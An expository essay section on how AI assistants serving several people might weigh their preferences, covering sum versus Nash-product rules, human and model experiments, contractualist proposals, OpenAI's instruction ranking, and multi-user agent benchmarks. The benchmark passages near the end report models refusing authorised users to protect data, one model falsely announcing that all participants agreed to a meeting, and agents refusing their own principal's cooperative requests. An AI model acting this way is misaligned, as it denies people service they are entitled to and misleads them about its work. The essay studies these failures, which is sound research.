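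For small groups, the older idea of watching what people do for themselves may work better. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people but doesn't know what each of them wants. The people act first, choosing among options for themselves, and the robot can't see how much each option is worth to them. It learns from their choices and then acts to maximise the sum of their utilities. To mislead the robot, people first have to choose something worse for themselves, which makes them less tempted to do it.

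*Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) shows that people's work reveals their preferences if they earn a large enough share of the rewards through their own actions. Suppose Ann could get better service from a robot later by spending her own days on errands she doesn't much want done. If she loses 4 for each day she pretends and gains 3 for each day the misled robot helps her, pretending benefits her only if the robot does more than four sevenths of the work.

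This gets around Gibbard's theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that any procedure with three or more possible results and no random element either lets one person decide or sometimes rewards lying. The protection weakens as the assistant takes over more of the work, because people then make fewer choices that require them to give something up. Someone who compares two chatbot answers for a developer usually gives up nothing by clicking on the wrong one.

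## 2024 to 2026: Which rule people judge fair, and what assistants with several users do

Training on pooled judgements gives people weights that nobody chose. A developer who wanted to choose the weights could start by asking people which compromises they find best. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people this in *Intuitions of Compromise*, using questions where the sum and the Nash product give different answers.

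### Fifty-one dollars for everyone

The participants imagined that their local health department wanted advice on three proposals affecting three groups of 33 people. In some questions the proposals cut the cost of a medical visit. In others they shortened the wait for an appointment or the journey to it, or added years to people's lives. The participants had to pick the "best compromise". One question offered these savings in dollars per visit:

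| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Proposal two has the highest sum, and proposal three has the highest product. In the main set of questions, every number was 1, 51 or 101. Apart from ties, the two rules could then disagree only on the choice shown in the table, between 51 for everybody and 101 for two groups with 1 for the third. A second set used random whole numbers from 1 to 101, and the rules disagreed on about 17 per cent of the possible questions.

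Nine numbers are a lot to compare, so Moore and colleagues also drew charts. In the first kind, the total area of a proposal's bars equals its sum. In the second, each proposal is a three-dimensional box whose volume equals its product. They tested four conditions with 102 people in each, all of them US workers on the online marketplace Mechanical Turk who had passed a test of reading such charts. Only about a fifth of the applicants passed. The results for the main set were:

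| Charts shown | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal | Chose the remaining proposal | Chose the shared answer when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 15% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% | 76% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 29% | 42% |

The charts don't seem to have pushed people towards the product, since support for it was highest among those who saw only the chart designed to display the sum. Without charts, people often struggled. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42 per cent chose it, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The random numbers showed the same trend towards the product.

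Moore and colleagues knew of only one earlier experiment that compared the two rules. In that experiment, Binmore and others found it harder to push people towards the sum than towards the alternatives. Moore's participants also preferred the product to Rawls's maximin rule when those two gave different answers.

### Why the even split may have won

These results don't show that people reject Harsanyi's sum, because the questions give amounts in dollars, days, minutes and years, whereas Harsanyi adds utilities. Suppose the benefit of a saving is its square root, so that the first 50 dollars help a patient more than the next 50. The total benefit is then about 21.1 under proposal two and 21.4 under proposal three, so a judge who counts everyone equally would also choose proposal three. The judge would make the same choice if the benefit were the logarithm of the saving, because adding the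 logarithms ranks the proposals in the same order as multiplying the savings.

A dislike of inequality would also explain most of the answers. Moore and colleagues tested a rule that adds up the gains and subtracts a penalty for the gaps between groups. For example, if we subtract half of the average gap between two groups from the average saving, proposal two scores about 34 and proposal three scores 51. People preferred the product whenever it disagreed with this rule, but at two of the penalty sizes tested, the rules never disagreed on the questions used. The main set of questions therefore can't distinguish people who multiply from people who add and moderately dislike inequality.

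The wording may also have favored the product, since people asked for a "compromise" may look for something in the middle and might answer differently if asked which proposal does the most good. The version of the task given to language models also suggested that several parties might have to accept slightly less "to best balance the desires of the group".

Nobody in these questions had any bargaining power, which is the biggest gap for the dispute between Nash and Harsanyi. The three groups were the same size, and none had a better alternative than the others if no proposal went ahead. Nakamura and Kaneko's version multiplies gains from a common baseline without letting threats or outside offers affect the result. Someone who likes multiplying gains this way may still object to it as an account of what a strong bargainer deserves.

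A small change to the questions would test this. Suppose one proposal saves each of three groups 51 dollars and another saves them 81, 35 and 35. The first has both the larger sum and the larger product. Suppose participants then learn that the first group could save 45 dollars at a private clinic without any agreement. That group now gains only 6 dollars from the even proposal, so the product of gains falls to about 15,600, compared with 44,100 for the uneven proposal. Nash's bargaining solution now selects the uneven proposal, while maximizing the sum still selects the even one. Participants who still chose the even proposal would be refusing to count the private clinic as a reason to give the first group more.

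The choice between the two rules may also matter less often than one would expect from the debate about them. Moore and colleagues applied both to three existing collections of moral judgements. The rules gave different answers in 1,521 of 98,694 cases about everyday dilemmas, 3 of 291 comparing demographic groups, and 89 of 12,600 about whom a driverless car should save. These rates depend heavily on how one turns the judgements into numbers. Michiel Bakker and others had earlier trained a language model to write statements that people with different opinions could accept, and found that the sum, the product and Rawls's rule performed about equally well.

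### The models' answers

Moore and colleagues asked language models the same questions, using words to describe the arithmetic behind the charts. Across the four conditions, GPT-4 chose the proposal favored by the product rule in 60 to 67 of the 72 questions on which the rules disagreed, and never chose the one favored by the sum rule. Claude 3 Opus chose the sum rule's proposal at most once per condition.

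The models did much worse where both rules favoured the same proposal, so their agreement with people may not be as strong as this result suggests. In those cases GPT-4 picked that proposal only 16 to 26 times out of 40, clearly better than guessing in just one condition. It could do the arithmetic, because it usually found the proposal with the largest area or volume when asked for that directly.

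Perhaps the models favored the most even proposal. In the example, they would then choose 51 for everybody, which also maximizes the product. But they would also choose 51 for everybody over savings of 101, 101 and 51, which leave no group worse off and two groups much better off. An assistant with this habit could leave Ann or Ben with less than it could have offered, without helping the other. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the test should be repeated before anyone assumes that current assistants do the same.

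### Agreeing on norms instead of adding preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues oppose the view that an AI serving several people should satisfy their aggregate preferences, whichever formula combines them. They therefore think the search for the right weights starts from a mistake.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people build their preferences out of reasons and values, and may have no fixed way to trade off, say, loyalty to a friend against success at work. If Ann can't compare two such outcomes, her preferences are incomplete and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply. They also deny that a rational agent has to maximise expected utility, so they would reject Harsanyi's premise that the group's ranking must meet the conditions of expected utility theory.

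Their other objections would remain even if everyone had a utility function. What people tell a developer may not reflect their welfare, or what they could accept as a rule for everybody. Developers may also ask for one kind of judgement and treat it as another. If Ben marks an answer as rude, he has judged it by a norm of politeness but might still find it the more useful answer, so a reward model that treats his mark as an overall preference misrepresents his judgement. Finding the best policy for everyone's combined preferences is also computationally intractable, and trying to find it gives people a reason to misreport what they want.

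Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to align each AI system with norms suited to its role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. This approach is contractualist, meaning it justifies a rule by showing that people would agree to it. A tutor, a medical adviser and a household assistant could then follow different norms, and nobody would need to combine all of humanity's preferences in one formula. Ann and Ben might agree that they take turns with errands, that their assistant never shows one person's messages to the other, and that any purchase over 200 pounds needs both signatures. They can accept these rules for different reasons and without comparing their utilities.

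A defender of adding utilities has a good reply. Suppose that each day one of two users, chosen by chance, has an errand worth 10 and the other has an errand worth 2. If they take turns, each gets an errand done every other day, with an average value of 6, so each averages 3 a day. If the assistant always runs the more urgent errand, as the equal-weight sum recommends, each averages 5. Before they know whose errands will be urgent, both should prefer that rule, so a contract between them may lead back to adding utilities.

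The contractualist can answer that the second arrangement needs the assistant to know which errand is more urgent. If it has to rely on what Ann and Ben tell it, each will soon call every errand urgent, whereas neither can gain by lying about whose turn it is. Taking turns and swapping days when both agree would capture some of the benefit. This is a practical case for simple norms, and a fairly strong one if the assistant can't check users' claims. It doesn't show that comparing people's gains is wrong when the assistant has reliable evidence about them.

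### What an imagined agreement would contain

Negotiating every rule would take too long for most decisions. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that an AI instead approximate the agreement that rational people would negotiate with perfect information and unlimited time. Since an AI can rarely work out what they would agree to, it should use methods that come close with less effort, and spend more effort where the extra accuracy is worth it. Moore and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that people make moral judgements in a similar way, by imagining a rough version of such an agreement.

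For Ann and Ben, the assistant could follow the turn-taking rule for ordinary errands, work out a likely bargain before it plans a holiday, and ask both of them before it signs a lease. This division of effort seems sensible, and someone who wanted the largest total could choose much the same one.

The ideal that these methods approximate is more controversial. If the imagined negotiators pursue their own interests, Sen's worker with nothing to fall back on still settles for 33 pounds, and a more accurate approximation would only come closer to that wage. A contractualist who finds that wage unfair has to restrict the negotiation before it starts, as Gauthier did with his proviso and Rawls with his veil. But Harsanyi would say that rational people behind the veil choose to maximize the sum of utilities. Appealing to agreement therefore doesn't settle the dispute about bargaining power until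 we know where the negotiators start.

### Companies rank instructions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by their source rather than weighting them. Fixed rules come first, followed by OpenAI's adjustable system rules, the instructions of the developer who built the application, and then those of the user. Guidelines, such as a preference against swearing, come last, and a user can override them implicitly. For example, asking for a realistic pirate permits swearing.

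When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. Even a small loss to the developer outweighs any gain to the user, so no pair of ordinary positive weights could reproduce this ranking. The rule is closer to Che and colleagues' method of maximising in rounds, with the developer in the first round and the user in the second. But a developer's instructions usually leave a lot open, and users decide most of what happens within those limits.

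*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why OpenAI doesn't ask its model to act as an impartial judge. The company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If it trained them to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for a very large number of people. OpenAI also argues that intelligence alone can't determine which trade-offs to make, and that published rules give people something definite to criticise.

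A model that privately weighed everyone's welfare would be hard to predict or correct, which is a serious reason to rank whose instructions take priority instead. But a ranking also settles moral questions, such as whether a developer should outrank a user. People who are neither developers nor users can't give the model instructions, so they depend on the fixed rules against serious harm.

Rank can't settle a conflict between people of the same rank. Suppose Ann and Ben share a conversation with an assistant. Ann types "Book the mountains", and then Ben types "Book the city". In the message format that OpenAI describes, both messages have the role of user, and a later instruction replaces a contradictory earlier one of equal authority. If the assistant applies this rule literally, Ben gets the holiday he wants because he typed last, and Ann can change that by typing again.

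That rule makes sense when one person changes their mind, which is probably the case it was written for. OpenAI also tells its models to respect the spirit of instructions and to use common sense about whether an earlier message still matters, so a good model might well ask the two of them to decide together. But the choice of holiday wouldn't depend on the order of the messages if the model maximized either the sum or the product of their gains.

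### Testing assistants with several users

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models on tasks with several users. They describe the general problem as maximising a weighted sum of the users' utilities within limits set by a policy, where someone outside the model chooses the weights. Their tests cover three special cases of this problem.

In the first, the model has to sort out conflicting instructions. A chief executive might tell it to stop developing a new product while an engineer asks it to continue. It should follow the more senior person and still carry out any requests that don't conflict. In the second, it guards confidential information, such as a salary database, and has to help authorised users without revealing any of it to others, some of whom lie about their authority. In the third, it schedules a meeting after asking everyone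 when they are free. The table gives scores out of 100 for five of the models.

| Model | Choosing which instructions to follow | Carrying them out | Protecting private information | Helping authorised users | Scheduling a meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
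| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 54.2 | 34.5 | 91.3 | 86.6 | 22.9 |

Nearly every model followed instructions less accurately when users' requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2 per cent with compatible requests to 86.8 per cent with conflicting ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 86 to 62 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score dropped as conversations went on, from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked information, but its low score for helping authorised users shows that it protected the information partly by refusing people who were entitled to it.

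Scheduling meetings was the hardest task. Even GLM-5.3, the best model at it, failed in a fifth of the conversations, and it did worse when people revealed only some of their constraints at first. Llama 3 70B sometimes announced that everybody had agreed when one participant had said the time was impossible. Another language model simulated the users, and Yang and colleagues found that the success rate depended on which model they used for this.

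These scores measure how well a model follows a policy that somebody has already chosen. The meeting task gives everyone equal weight, but every required person must be able to attend, so the model never has to decide whether a large inconvenience to Ann matters more than a small one to Ben. Yang and colleagues leave combining preferences under more varied weights to future work. They also warn that the authority ranking is a test setting, not a recommendation. In real use, they want authority to come from ownership, delegation or consent, and users to be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

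The failures still matter because an assistant that loses track of who asked for what can't apply Nash's rule or Harsanyi's. The interfaces in the test had no separate role for each user, so the researchers had to combine everyone's messages into a single user message with the speakers labelled. Yang and colleagues suspect that, without an explicit rule for conflicts, a model may favour whoever writes most assertively or appears most often. If so, Ann would gain influence by repeating herself, whatever weights the designer intended.

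Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, study agents that have only one principal but also talk to other people, such as a vendor they are negotiating with. They tested 13 models on 75 tasks and found a sharp split between the models. An agent can fail by helping whoever it is talking to, or by becoming so guarded that it refuses when its own principal asks it to cooperate.

If Ann and Ben each had a loyal agent of this kind, the two agents would bargain as Nash's bargainers do, and neither would be responsible for deciding what is fair to both. Li and Shi's test checks, in part, whether the agent leaks information. In a real negotiation, a leak could cost Ann money, since a vendor who learned that she had no other supplier could hold out for a higher price.
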